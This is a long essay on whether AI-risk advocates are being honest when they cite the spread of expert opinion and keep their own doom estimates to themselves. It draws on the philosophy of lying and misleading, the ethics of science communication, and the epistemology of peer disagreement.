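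This difference leaves the listener with a remedy, which is to ask a follow-up question. Suppose someone who knows who smashed a window answers a question about it with "I was not there at the time". A suspicious questioner can ask, "but do you know who did it?", and the person must then tell the truth or lie. A senator can question a witness this way, but people watching a clip of the hearing can't. Rees similarly objected that the remedy helps only listeners who suspect something and can press the point. Webber answers that the argument is for a general attitude that protects credibility, and doesn't depend on every victim being able to ask. Even so, advocates who speak mostly to audiences that can't reply shouldn't take much comfort from the remedy.

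### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, one can set out the case against reporting only the spread of views:

1. The advocate believes that catastrophe is very likely.
2. The audience wants to know what the advocate believes.
3. An advocate who reports only the spread implies that they are unsure themselves.
4. To imply this knowingly is to mislead the audience.

If it is also wrong to mislead people about whether they are likely to die, the advocate shouldn't report only the spread of views. The argument also applies to moderate researchers. A researcher who puts the chance of doom at 10% but tells frightened campaigners only that some experts expect everyone to die has misled them too.

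The conclusion rules out only silence that listeners will mistake for doubt. An advocate can satisfy it by stating an estimate, by saying "I'm more worried than most of these people," or by openly refusing to answer. People who make this argument in AI safety usually want advocates to do more than that.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, set a stricter standard of honesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They argue that people who conceal what they think are lying, whatever they intend, if others will predictably end up with false beliefs as a result. They apply this to people in AI safety who privately thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI but considered this infeasible. To keep their influence, these people argued in public for something milder, while taking care never to state an outright falsehood. Leahy and Alfour's main example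 is the responsible scaling policy, a company's plan for continuing to build more powerful AI under stated safety conditions. Many safety researchers, they write, endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private belief that in a saner world all such work would stop.

They complained that when they called for a stop, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community disagreed. If they were right about what their colleagues privately thought, the public had a false picture of the community because so many of its members were being tactical about what they said publicly. An advocate who reports the field's spread of views relies on other people having been candid about their own. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but a summary of what prominent people say in public repeats all their evasions.

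The most popular reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". The commenter agreed that hiding one's beliefs in this way is misleading and perhaps dishonest, but thought that most people wouldn't call it a lie or consider it equally bad. The commenter also defended campaigning for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere. Both points seem right, but they don't answer most of the original complaint, because Leahy and Alfour were accusing people of concealing the preference.

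Alfour defended the broad use of the word "lying" in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*. He defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers omissions and even accidents. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding. He also says honest people can consistently lie if they repeat in good faith the opinions of their group, and the group has ready answers to every objection.

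Under a definition this broad, the blunt speakers it is meant to defend could count as dishonest. An advocate who sincerely gives a 95% chance of doom has spread anti-information if that estimate is a product of group thinking and far too high. The same is true if listeners predictably mistake the 95% for the whole field's view. The philosophers' narrower terms have the advantage of distinguishing people who are wrong from people who are deceiving.

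### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) of MIRI urges people, especially those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe about the dangers "loudly and often". His case doesn't depend on calling anyone a liar. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI systems would lead to a superintelligence that wiped everyone out. He thought this could start in as little as three years.

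When readers asked what he meant by courage, Soares gave examples. A courageous speaker might say that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be running it, or tell a listener that on the speaker's model "this is your most likely cause of death". He even counted as courageous an imagined developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but who is building it anyway in the belief that they'll do it better than the next person. (Soares thought the action perhaps a bit cowardly, but the statement frank.)

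He put two examples on the other side. In the first, someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says everyone can agree it would be bad if AIs helped terrorists make bioweapons. In the second, someone who thinks the chance of disaster is substantial urges people to focus on AI even if the chance is very small, because the consequences are so huge. Both examples depend on what the speaker believes. A biosecurity specialist who worries mainly about bioweapons could make the first remark with complete candour.

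Soares's test is whether a speaker has conveyed the core of the situation as they see it, including how dire it is. The test concerns content, not tone, so a speaker can pass it while telling a senator that he needn't agree and that they can still work together where their interests overlap. But it requires candour, which is a higher standard than not misleading people. The dinner guests may have misled nobody and would still fail. Soares supports this standard partly by claiming that bluntness works, citing the warm reception early readers gave his book, but whether bluntness works is a separate question from whether honesty requires it.

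Part of Soares's case concerns what people imply. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. They didn't follow his advice, and the bill was vetoed. Soares thought politicians saw it as an attempt by established firms to keep out competitors. He argued that anyone who really expected everybody to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that people can often tell when something is "fishy". On this view, campaigners reveal or disguise their beliefs through what they ask for as well as what they say. The minimum-wage reply applies here too, because a modest demand may show only what its supporters think can pass. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial.

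Even readers who liked the post resisted a general duty to speak. One strongly agreed that people who share their concerns should do so without shame, but was not convinced that they should always share them. Another noticed that the speakers in all the frank examples used "I", while those in the evasive ones spoke for everybody or told listeners what to care about. That reader thought the first-person statements left the listener freer to disagree.

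### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of MIRI's leaders, but "very likely" should be qualified with "if humanity stays on its current course." Soares says that someone whose overall estimate is low because they expect humanity to come to its senses should still say plainly that humanity is currently on course for disaster. If an advocate's estimate for the current course is far higher than their overall estimate, giving only the overall one could mislead people as badly as reporting only the field's spread of views.

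The claim about what audiences want is less well supported. A legislator who asks how dangerous AI is wants to learn about AI, and one witness's beliefs matter only as evidence. In the December 2024 exchange with a MIRI employee, Seth Herd held that the public wants a broad view to guide policy and, for that purpose, has less trust in a speaker who gives only their own estimate. If so, reporting the spread gives the legislator more of what they want. But they would presumably also like to know which way the witness leans, so they can allow for it when judging the witness's choice of surveys and examples. A modest version of premise 2 therefore holds. People who listen to an advocate usually want to know what the advocate believes, though it may not be the main thing they want.

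Whether reporting only the spread implies doubt depends on who is speaking. Suppose someone asks an AI safety researcher, introduced as an expert, "How likely is this?" and the researcher answers that estimates range from 1% to 99%. By the reasoning of the South of France example, the listener will conclude that the researcher can't narrow it down. A reporter who gave the same answer would imply much less doubt, because audiences expect reporters to relay what others think. If Soares gave it, few people who had seen the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would think he was undecided. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for advocates who present themselves as having a judgement to offer and whose views the audience doesn't already know.

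Hedged language raises the same difficulty. An advocate who puts the chance of doom at 95% may say that AI "might" kill everyone. Marsili argues in *Lying and Certainty* that a speaker lies only if they are more confident that a statement is false than that it is true, so by that standard the advocate isn't lying. Marsili also observes that people judge understatement more leniently than overstatement. If someone thinks it 75% likely that a country has weapons of mass destruction, "Perhaps it has them" sounds prudent, while "Certainly it has them" sounds like an overclaim. Yet both are 25 points from the speaker's belief if "perhaps" expresses about 50% and "certainly" 100%.

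Leniency toward understatement does little to excuse advocates who tone down their views. Marsili points out that both the direction and the size of the gap between stated and actual confidence matter, and the gap between 95% and "perhaps" (read as 50%) is 45 points. Understatement also seems prudent mainly because listeners lose little by it, so it isn't prudent for a lookout who is nearly sure there is an iceberg ahead to report only that there might be one.

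Premise 4 depends on the word "knowingly". Saul counts a statement as deliberately misleading only if the speaker intends the false belief. An advocate might cite the spread to inform people, foreseeing but not intending that some will take it as a sign of doubt. Saul has a further category, negligent misleading, for careless cases. Her example is a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling, without considering that many people don't know about a shortage of tests. She suggests that people in a public role have to take more care than a bartender chatting with a friend. That surely applies to advocates who address the public about extinction, so saying that they never meant to seem unsure is a limited defence.

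Saul distinguishes both from misuse by third parties, as when the official does explain the shortage and somebody edits the explanation out. If an advocate gives both a personal estimate and the field's spread, and a news programme broadcasts only one of them, the advocate hasn't misled anyone but may still have some duty to correct the record. Saul approves of how Mebane, a scholar of election fraud, responded when conspiracy theorists used his earlier work on a statistical test after the 2020 American election. He quickly published a paper explaining that the test didn't apply to their figures.

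### Herd's defence

Herd's claim that reporting other people's opinions is just as honest as reporting one's own is correct about the sentences themselves. "Experts disagree widely" is true, and a person who says it believes it. It is a complete and honest reply to a listener who has asked what experts think, but if the listener has asked what the speaker thinks, it leaves the question unanswered and implies that the speaker has no estimate to give.

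In the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Herd added that only a radical standard of honesty would fault people for not giving the most emphasis to the least convincing part of their view, and that such a standard would be hard to reconcile with having any communications strategy. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that advocates open with their own estimate, but it doesn't address leaving out both the estimate and every other sign of what they think.

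He also suggested that the "we" in "we're really not sure" can stand for humanity. A nearly certain advocate can honestly use it that way only in some sentences. "Humanity hasn't reached agreement" is true whatever the advocate believes. "Nobody knows yet" is riskier, because an advocate who considers the danger as plain as water flowing downhill presumably thinks that some people do know. That advocate would be lying, even after explaining that "we" meant humanity. Herd could say it sincerely because he had a view but still thought the question was open. Listeners will probably take a bare "we" to include the speaker, so an advocate who means humanity should say "humanity".

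Herd also gave MIRI advice that makes his position harder to defend. He suggested that it tell audiences it comes from a tradition of speaking to inform, not to persuade, and that it tries "to say just what we believe". Saying this invites listeners to treat whatever MIRI says as its own opinion, so if it then reported only that experts are split, listeners would have more reason than usual to think MIRI was undecided.

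### Do science communicators have to be sincere?

All of this assumes that people who speak to the public about technical matters should be sincere. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent, and that insisting on these virtues can be politically dangerous.

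Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out this argument in detail before rejecting it. Much of what the public learns from science comes from institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which report a consensus. A listener reasons that the institution would assert a claim only if it met scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the spokesperson privately thinks, so a scientist who dissents from a panel's conclusion can properly announce it, just as a creationist biology teacher can properly teach evolution. It would be improper for a scientist to assert a claim based on evidence that nobody has yet reviewed, even if the scientist sincerely believes it.

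John goes further on uncertainty. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf but cries that a pack is attacking, because the villagers wouldn't come out for a single animal. The cry is false, but it leads them to the true belief that the sheep are in danger. John accepts that honesty about uncertainty should be the default, but thinks institutions should aim for what will get listeners to accept claims it is in their interest to believe. His alternative rule forbids "wishful speaking", which means passing off poorly established claims as established to achieve some practical end.

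Figdor objects that the shepherd treats the villagers just as paternalistically as a wishful speaker would. She also argues that John takes public deference to science for granted. People now choose among scientific bodies, companies, news outlets and social media, and an institution that can't count on their deference has to earn it, partly by being open. Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would not tell the patient, some of them from an unsubstantiated fear of suicide. Moore argues that experts often don't trust lay people, even though they complain that lay people don't trust them. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalistic. But Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* supports John's practical worry, arguing that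 some forms of openness reduce trust, at least among people with an overly idealized view of how science works.

Even if John is right about the IPCC, his argument gives advocates little justification for withholding their own estimates. He holds that a spokesperson need not be sincere when an institution with reliable procedures has vetted the claim. Neither MIRI nor anyone else has a comparable process for vetting doom estimates. The field's spread of views hasn't been vetted this way either, since it consists largely of quick answers to survey questions. Listeners therefore have to rely on the speaker, and they need to know what the speaker thinks.

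John's rule against wishful speaking is more useful here, and it counts against some blunt advocates. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is not well established by ordinary scientific standards. An advocate who presents it as a scientific finding to win a treaty would seem to break the rule, but one who presents it as a personal conclusion, with the reasons, probably doesn't. The wolf story should worry everyone in the dispute. By its reasoning, a moderate researcher who believes the risk is 10% could announce near-certain doom, and someone who believes doom is nearly certain could put the risk at 50%, as long as each expected the falsehood to move people in the right direction.

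### Four cases

The honesty argument is strongest when somebody asks a direct question. If a senator asks witnesses for their p(doom), as Chuck Schumer once did, a witness who has a definite view but replies with survey results has dodged the question. The witness can give the estimate with the condition it depends on, describe it in words, or openly decline to answer. A witness who thinks the surveys deserve more weight than their own opinion can say that too. Dodging may gain the witness very little, because the senator can always ask again for the witness's own view.

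Unprompted speech is different because no one has asked a question that determines how much the speaker must reveal. A researcher who gives a talk on deepfakes and never mentions extinction has withheld a belief, but it would be strange to call the talk dishonest. It would no longer be strange if the talk were billed as "What worries me most about AI", or if the researcher called bioweapons the real danger while thinking superintelligence a far greater one. Soares's dinner falls between these cases. The guests were invited to speak their minds, and they gave the nuclear example. Whether they misled the official depends on whether he took it to be their chief worry. If he did, they should have foreseen it.

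Outside these situations, a duty to speak up has to rest on something other than honesty, such as a duty to warn. Climate scientists have had a similar debate. James Hansen complained that his colleagues' reticence about threats such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet makes an effective response less likely. Peacock (2018) takes up this complaint in *A different kind of rigor* and looks to professional ethics, particularly those of emergency room doctors, for guidance on when to speak out. A doctor is obliged to tell a patient about a dangerous condition even if the patient doesn't ask the right question, and this obligation doesn't derive from the rule against lying. An advocate who is nearly sure that everyone is in danger has a similar reason to be candid, though its strength depends on whether telling people would help.

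Listeners don't normally expect to learn an author's private views from an official statement written for an employer. A press officer at an AI company who writes "The company believes that its safeguards are adequate" has asserted something about the company. Figdor suggests that the creationist teacher could sincerely begin with "According to evolutionary biologists". Such attribution lets an employee do the job without vouching for the content. Alfour is stricter, and thinks people who would lose their jobs by being honest should take that as a strong signal to leave. That seems right for an employee who has to say "I believe" about something they don't believe, but excessive for one who only has to report the employer's position accurately.

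The organisation, however, can mislead people about its own views. If everyone who runs it expects catastrophe and its statement says only that experts differ, the public will get the wrong idea of what its leaders think, even if the statement attributes each view to its source. An organisation can also overstate its internal agreement. MIRI's researchers have given quite different estimates, so an unqualified "MIRI thinks" can hide their disagreement.

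The most difficult case is a speaker who cites the spread only because it persuades better, which one might call manipulation because of the motive. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think*, a forum post on honesty, argues that people choose among true statements with an eye to their effect whenever they speak. It concludes that a rule against false statements achieves less than it seems to, since a determined persuader will find true statements that have the same effect. If everyone chooses their words this way, nobody could be honest if a mixed motive were enough to make a statement dishonest, so it can't be enough.

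A better test is how the spread persuades listeners. If it convinces them because a worried majority in a survey is better evidence than one worried activist, the speaker is giving them a good reason and wouldn't mind adding, "For what it's worth, I'm much more pessimistic than these people." But if it convinces them because they take the speaker for a neutral party with no firm opinion, that sentence would ruin the effect, and the speaker leaves it out for that reason. The true report then persuades through a false belief about the speaker, and all four premises hold. Herd mostly argues for citing the spread on the honest ground that several experts are more credible than one. But a speaker who took his advice and hid a near-certainty because it "sounds crazy" would be relying on concealment, which MIRI's own rules forbid where its intentions are concerned.

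### A belief and a number

A duty to tell people what one believes doesn't automatically include a duty to give a percentage. None of Soares's examples of courage includes one. Leahy and Alfour wanted organisations to declare that without a stop there is "more than a 10% chance" that everyone will die, a statement that people with estimates of 15% and 95% could both sign. They called Paul Christiano's silence the loudest, though he published a detailed list of doom estimates that same year. They wanted him to say publicly that AGI progress should stop, which giving a probability doesn't do.

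Stating a number can even be the less honest choice. Grice describes clashes in which a speaker can't be as informative as the listener would like without claiming more than the evidence supports. An advocate faces such a clash when somebody demands a figure and the advocate feels that catastrophe is very likely, but with a confidence that varies between 70% and 99% from week to week. Answering "Very likely, and I can't be more exact" describes that state of mind more accurately than answering "95%".

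Verbal descriptions of risk can be too vague. An advocate could say "a serious risk" whether they think the chance is 5% or 95%. If a legislator is trying to find out which, and the advocate has a fairly definite figure in mind, the phrase is evasive. Honesty seems to require about as much precision as the advocate's belief has and the question calls for. Often that will be a range or a comparison, such as "more likely than not".

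Soares thinks that the numbers can distract from the main point. People who lean towards a 90% risk, he wrote in the comments on his post, sometimes give wavering answers because they don't want to seem overconfident to colleagues who say 25%. He would rather they went back to saying that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, which strikes him as plainly reckless. But one reader who took the 25% view replied that they couldn't honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop they wanted. At 25%, the reader argued, many possible futures go well if left alone, and a badly designed halt could spoil them. The reader compared the slogan to Iranian leftists' calls for an end to the Shah's regime. The leftists were right in a sense, but gave too little thought to how it would end. For that reader, leaving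 out the number would have meant endorsing a demand whose merits depended on it.

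## Whether an advocate's own number should already reflect other people's views

An advocate may have two estimates to choose from, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one adjusted for other people's views. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that he himself put the existential risk from AI above 50%, but held back from saying so because other people thought it was lower. When he took account of the opinions of everybody he knew, he got 10–20%. The public usually hears the lower figure. In a remark quoted by TechSpot, Hinton gave it as the chance that AI systems take over and called it "just a wild guess", without mentioning that his own estimate was much higher.

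If Hinton is right to adjust his estimate, other advocates probably should too. Someone who reaches 95% from the arguments, and then learns that equally able and well-informed colleagues reached 10%, would settle on a number in between. Their honest estimate would then be closer to the field's spread of views, so it would matter less whether they publicized that estimate or the spread. Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement.

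### Splitting the difference

Five friends agree to divide a restaurant bill equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right. He makes a similar argument about two weather forecasters with equal records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. He thinks each should move towards the other's estimate, even though they can't settle the matter by redoing a sum.

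In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls this the equal weight view and supports it with an example about horse races. You and a friend judge a long series of close finishes, and at first you think you are equally good at it. Suppose that whenever you disagreed, you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you were much the better judge without ever learning who won. Elga considers that absurd, so you can't have been entitled to the 70%.

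In a later paper, Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls positions of this kind "conciliatory", and calls positions that let people keep their confidence "steadfast". By simple averaging, an advocate at 95% who meets one peer at 10% should move to 52.5%. With nine peers at 10%, the advocate should move to (95 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 18.5%. (Averaging is only a rough stand-in for equal weight. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that the most obvious ways of making the idea precise are untenable by Bayesian standards.)

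Christensen doesn't accept great confidence as a reason to keep your view when someone disagrees. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which players add three numbers to get their ticket's number. You do the sum for a friend's ticket, find that it doesn't match the winning number, and are almost certain that she has lost. Then she does the sum and says she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should drop a lot, because she is no more likely than you to have made a mistake.

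Christensen thinks, however, that you could more or less ignore the friend at the restaurant if she had announced that each share was $450, more than the whole bill. You have compared the share with the total, a check that hardly ever fails, and she evidently hasn't. Advocates who find the danger as obvious as water flowing downhill seem to regard a 10% estimate the same way. But the argument for near-certain doom is much more like the long addition than like that check, because it has many steps, concerns machines that nobody has built, and is familiar to most of the moderate researchers who reject its conclusion.

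It is hard to see how an advocate could accept that a moderate's estimate is as reasonable as their own and still leave their own unchanged. In another of Christensen's cases, two doctors study the same patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that would call for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe the treatment while admitting that the colleague's estimate is just as well supported. An advocate who wants governments to halt an industry is in a similar position. They seem to have to either argue that the moderates have misjudged the evidence or move their own estimate towards the moderates'.

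### Sticking to the evidence

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20%, and one arrives at 20% while the other arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view both should move to 50%, so the person who made no mistake has to move as far as the person who made a large one.

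In Kelly's next case, two people misread evidence that supports only 30%, one reaching 70% and the other 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. If giving both estimates equal weight were enough to make a belief reasonable, 80% would now be reasonable for them to believe, though neither had any good reason for such a high number before they met. This should worry any close-knit group, because colleagues at an organisation where everyone is above 90% could reassure one another in the same way, and so could a group of moderates.

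Kelly thinks that people should take their peers' views into account, although in 2005 he was much closer to saying they could ignore them. He now imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues one at a time. Each independently declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but Kelly thinks the mathematician should still become less confident, because even good mathematicians make mistakes and unanimous rejection by colleagues is a sign of one. In his view, what people should believe depends on both the evidence and what their peers made of it.

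On this account, an advocate at 95% who has read the arguments correctly can stay well above the midpoint after meeting one moderate, but should come down somewhat. One who has misread them should have been lower all along. The trouble is that both will think they are the first. (Kelly also thinks that people with the same evidence can reasonably differ a little, but in his example one person is at 70% and the other only slightly lower, which is no help with a gap between 95% and 10%.)

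Kelly and the conciliatory philosophers agree more closely as the number of peers grows. Kelly accepts that if enough reliable people independently assess the same evidence, their combined opinions will outweigh anyone's own reading of it. So an advocate who disagrees with dozens of colleagues can't rely on Kelly alone, and also has to argue that the colleagues aren't really peers, that they lack some of the evidence, or that they didn't reach their views independently.

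### Who counts as an equal

In Elga's usage, you count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Intelligence and knowledge aren't enough. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer and needn't move halfway toward Beth's view.

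Some people with high doom estimates consider much lower ones unreasonable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a 2023 remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He put doom at 70% and thought that people below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". If he is right about them, their estimates give him little reason to lower his.

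But Elga lets Ann discount Beth only because they disagree so deeply that no common ground is left from which to judge her. If they agreed on most political questions and differed only on abortion and a few related ones, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. An advocate may be able to discount someone like Yann LeCun, who rejects nearly all of the advocate's picture of AI risk. Moderate AI safety researchers are much harder to discount, because they usually accept that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and disagree mainly about how likely people are to build one.

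The physician and effective altruist Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, suggests asking anyone who explains away the experts' views how they are any better. An advocate might say that the salaries of moderates at AI companies depend on optimism. This may well bias the moderates, but they may also know more about the systems, and someone who has built a career on warnings has incentives too. Lewis is especially suspicious of explanations so general that they leave the speaker with no peers.

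### Evidence that others lack, and opinions they share

Elga also describes a man who trusts his weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. An advocate who thinks their colleagues have missed an argument could likewise ask what those colleagues would say after hearing it.

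Lewis proposes testing an argument's strength by publishing it. If experts read it and change their minds, it was as strong as its author thought, but if their views barely change, the author should think less of it. He passes on a suggestion that a believer and a sceptic bet on how a paid expert will react to the work, with whoever predicts wrongly covering the expert's fee.

MIRI has in effect been running this test for about two decades, and the results depend on the readers. Most of the machine learning researchers and others in Field's small survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so an advocate can fairly say that many AI researchers don't know the case for doom. An advocate can't say the same of people in AI safety. Seth Herd told the MIRI employee that he had spent at least a hundred hours following Yudkowsky's reasoning and concluded that Yudkowsky was far too certain.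 He added that Yudkowsky's discussions with other experts always end in a clash of intuitions. If so, neither side has a fact left to share that the other lacks, and the case is close to the one that Elga and Christensen had in mind.

The remaining defence is that the colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have each assessed a question independently, your own assessment should count for only a hundredth. Kelly replies that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. They had evidently picked up their teachers' views, so someone weighing their opinions should treat them as closer to two opinions than to several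 hundred.

People who work on AI risk read the same essays, attend the same meetings and hear one another's numbers, so a hundred moderates who put the chance of doom at 10% might represent only a handful of independent judgements. But the same concern applies to people who put it at 95%, many of whom learned the argument from Yudkowsky. An advocate can't dismiss the majority for this reason while citing allies as confirmation.

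### The modesty debate

Lewis wrote his essay for effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps heavily with AI safety. He went further than most philosophers, arguing that in nearly every case your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one of your peers, and that experts should count for more than you do. He compared the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Yudkowsky was a target of the wider debate, and his new book inspired a blog post, *Epistemic modesty* (2017), that appeared a few days after Lewis's essay.

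Lewis argues that you can be modest without throwing away your own reasons, contrary to the usual objection. In his example, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, give 80% and 40% to the claim that a tree is an oak. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so if he averages the two numbers and then raises the result because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts those reasons twice.

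Lewis suggests finding the people best placed to answer a question and believing what they agree on, or having little confidence in any answer if they disagree. Experts disagree about AI risk, so this leads roughly to what Herd wanted MIRI to tell the public, that nobody knows yet. This approach also requires choosing the experts, which is difficult. In Lewis's example, someone in the early 1940s asks whether bombs will soon become vastly more powerful. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. People with high doom estimates can easily see themselves as the physicists. Lewis concedes that picking the right group may require some understanding of the subject, so modesty may still depend on the personal judgement it was supposed to replace.

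Critics also object that most philosophers who study disagreement don't accept strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis replies that we should be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, similarly concluded that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice when the disagreement is about disagreement itself, and that a workable one has to make an exception for that subject. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in the conciliatory view than it allowed him to be.

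None of this does much to defend an advocate who puts the chance of doom at 95%. The objection shows that no rule of deference can apply to everything, but people can accept that and still think they should listen to others when forecasting AI.

### Impressions and beliefs

People can listen to others and still keep track of their own views. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy they are. You can use their reasons, if you know them, but not the fact that they hold the view. Your all-things-considered belief takes account of that fact too. Hinton's figure above 50% is an independent impression, and his 10–20% is an all-things-considered belief.

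The distinction is older than the terms for it, but according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, few people used it until about 2017, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts took it up. Lewis arrived at the same distinction and called the two figures "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". A reader who replied to Lewis added a figure between them, for what you believe after allowing for the chance that your own model is wrong but before consulting anyone else. This middle figure is easy to forget. For example, someone whose argument supports an estimate of 95% if all its steps are sound, but who has often been wrong about long arguments, might lower the estimate to 80% before hearing from anyone who disagrees.

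A small calculation shows why a listener needs to know which figure they are hearing. Suppose that everyone starts with a 10% chance of doom, or odds of 1 to 9. Two researchers each find a piece of evidence that is three times as likely to exist if doom is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, so each researcher, working alone, reaches 25%. If the two pieces of evidence are separate, in the sense that neither makes the other more or less likely once we know whether doom is coming, someone who has both should multiply by 3 twice:

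1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or even odds, which is 50%.

Averaging the two researchers' estimates of 25% would give 25%, but the right conclusion is 50%. Lewis mentions an extreme example by the computer scientist Hal Finney, in which two coins are tossed and two people each see a different one. Both coins are heads, so each person puts the chance of two heads at a half. Once they hear each other's answer, both can be certain that the coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

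Now suppose that the second researcher hears about the first one's result, correctly takes it into account, and reports 50%. A listener who doesn't know this will treat the first report as worth a factor of 3 and the second as worth a factor of 9, since that is what it takes to get from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds. The listener then calculates

1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%.

The first researcher's evidence has been counted twice. The two researchers may also have read the same argument and never had separate evidence. In that case only one factor of 3 applies, and the right answer stays at 25%.

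| What the researchers did | What they report | What the evidence supports | What a listener gets by treating the reports as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found separate evidence and didn't confer | 25% and 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Found separate evidence, and the second absorbed the first's view | 25% and 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Read the same argument | 25% and 25% | 25% | 50% |

The top and bottom rows contain identical reports, so a listener can't work out which answer is right by applying a formula to the numbers alone. The error from counting shared evidence more than once also grows quickly with the number of reports. If ten people read the same argument and each reports 25%, a listener who treats their reports as independent will reach odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of doom.

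Double counting can lower estimates as well. Hinton's 10–20% already includes the opinions of people he knows. Anyone who averages it with those people's estimates counts them twice and gives Hinton's own judgement very little weight. If his acquaintances are reassured that even Hinton says only 10–20%, they are partly relying on their own opinions.

### Which of the two to publish

Aird recommends being willing to report either figure and always saying which one it is. Lewis thinks that when people have to pick one, the impression is usually more useful to publish, since others can combine it with their own. The title of a draft *EA Concepts* page recommends sharing impressions before credences. Aird is worried about information cascades, in which each person adjusts to the people who spoke earlier until a whole community is confident of something that few of its members worked out for themselves.

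A reader replying to Lewis simulated a crowd taking turns to guess the weight of a cow. Each guess was a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more weight people gave to the crowd, the more slowly its average approached the true weight. Deferring may therefore improve one person's guess while making the group worse at learning. This supports the MIRI employee's remark that the views of MIRI's leaders are valuable partly because they don't follow the trend. If everybody who privately arrived at 95% announced 20% out of modesty, nobody would know that some careful people find the arguments overwhelming.

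These are good reasons for researchers to share their impressions with one another. They are weaker when the listener is a legislator or a newspaper reader, who won't collect a dozen impressions and combine them, adjusting for shared sources. Such a listener takes "I think there's a 95% chance that we all die" as the speaker's final belief, the one they would act on. If the speaker would actually act on 40%, the statement misleads in the way Grice described, even though 95% accurately reports how the arguments look to the speaker.

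The problem is worse for advocates because they ask for action. Aird bases his own decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his unorthodox theories in public but thinks that, as dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. By that standard, a campaigner can contribute an impression of 95% to the debate, but should justify a demand for a worldwide halt with the lower, all-things-considered number. This may weaken the campaign less than it seems to, because a person who comes down from 95% to 20% after listening to colleagues still thinks there is a one-in-five chance of everyone dying, and could want the same treaty.

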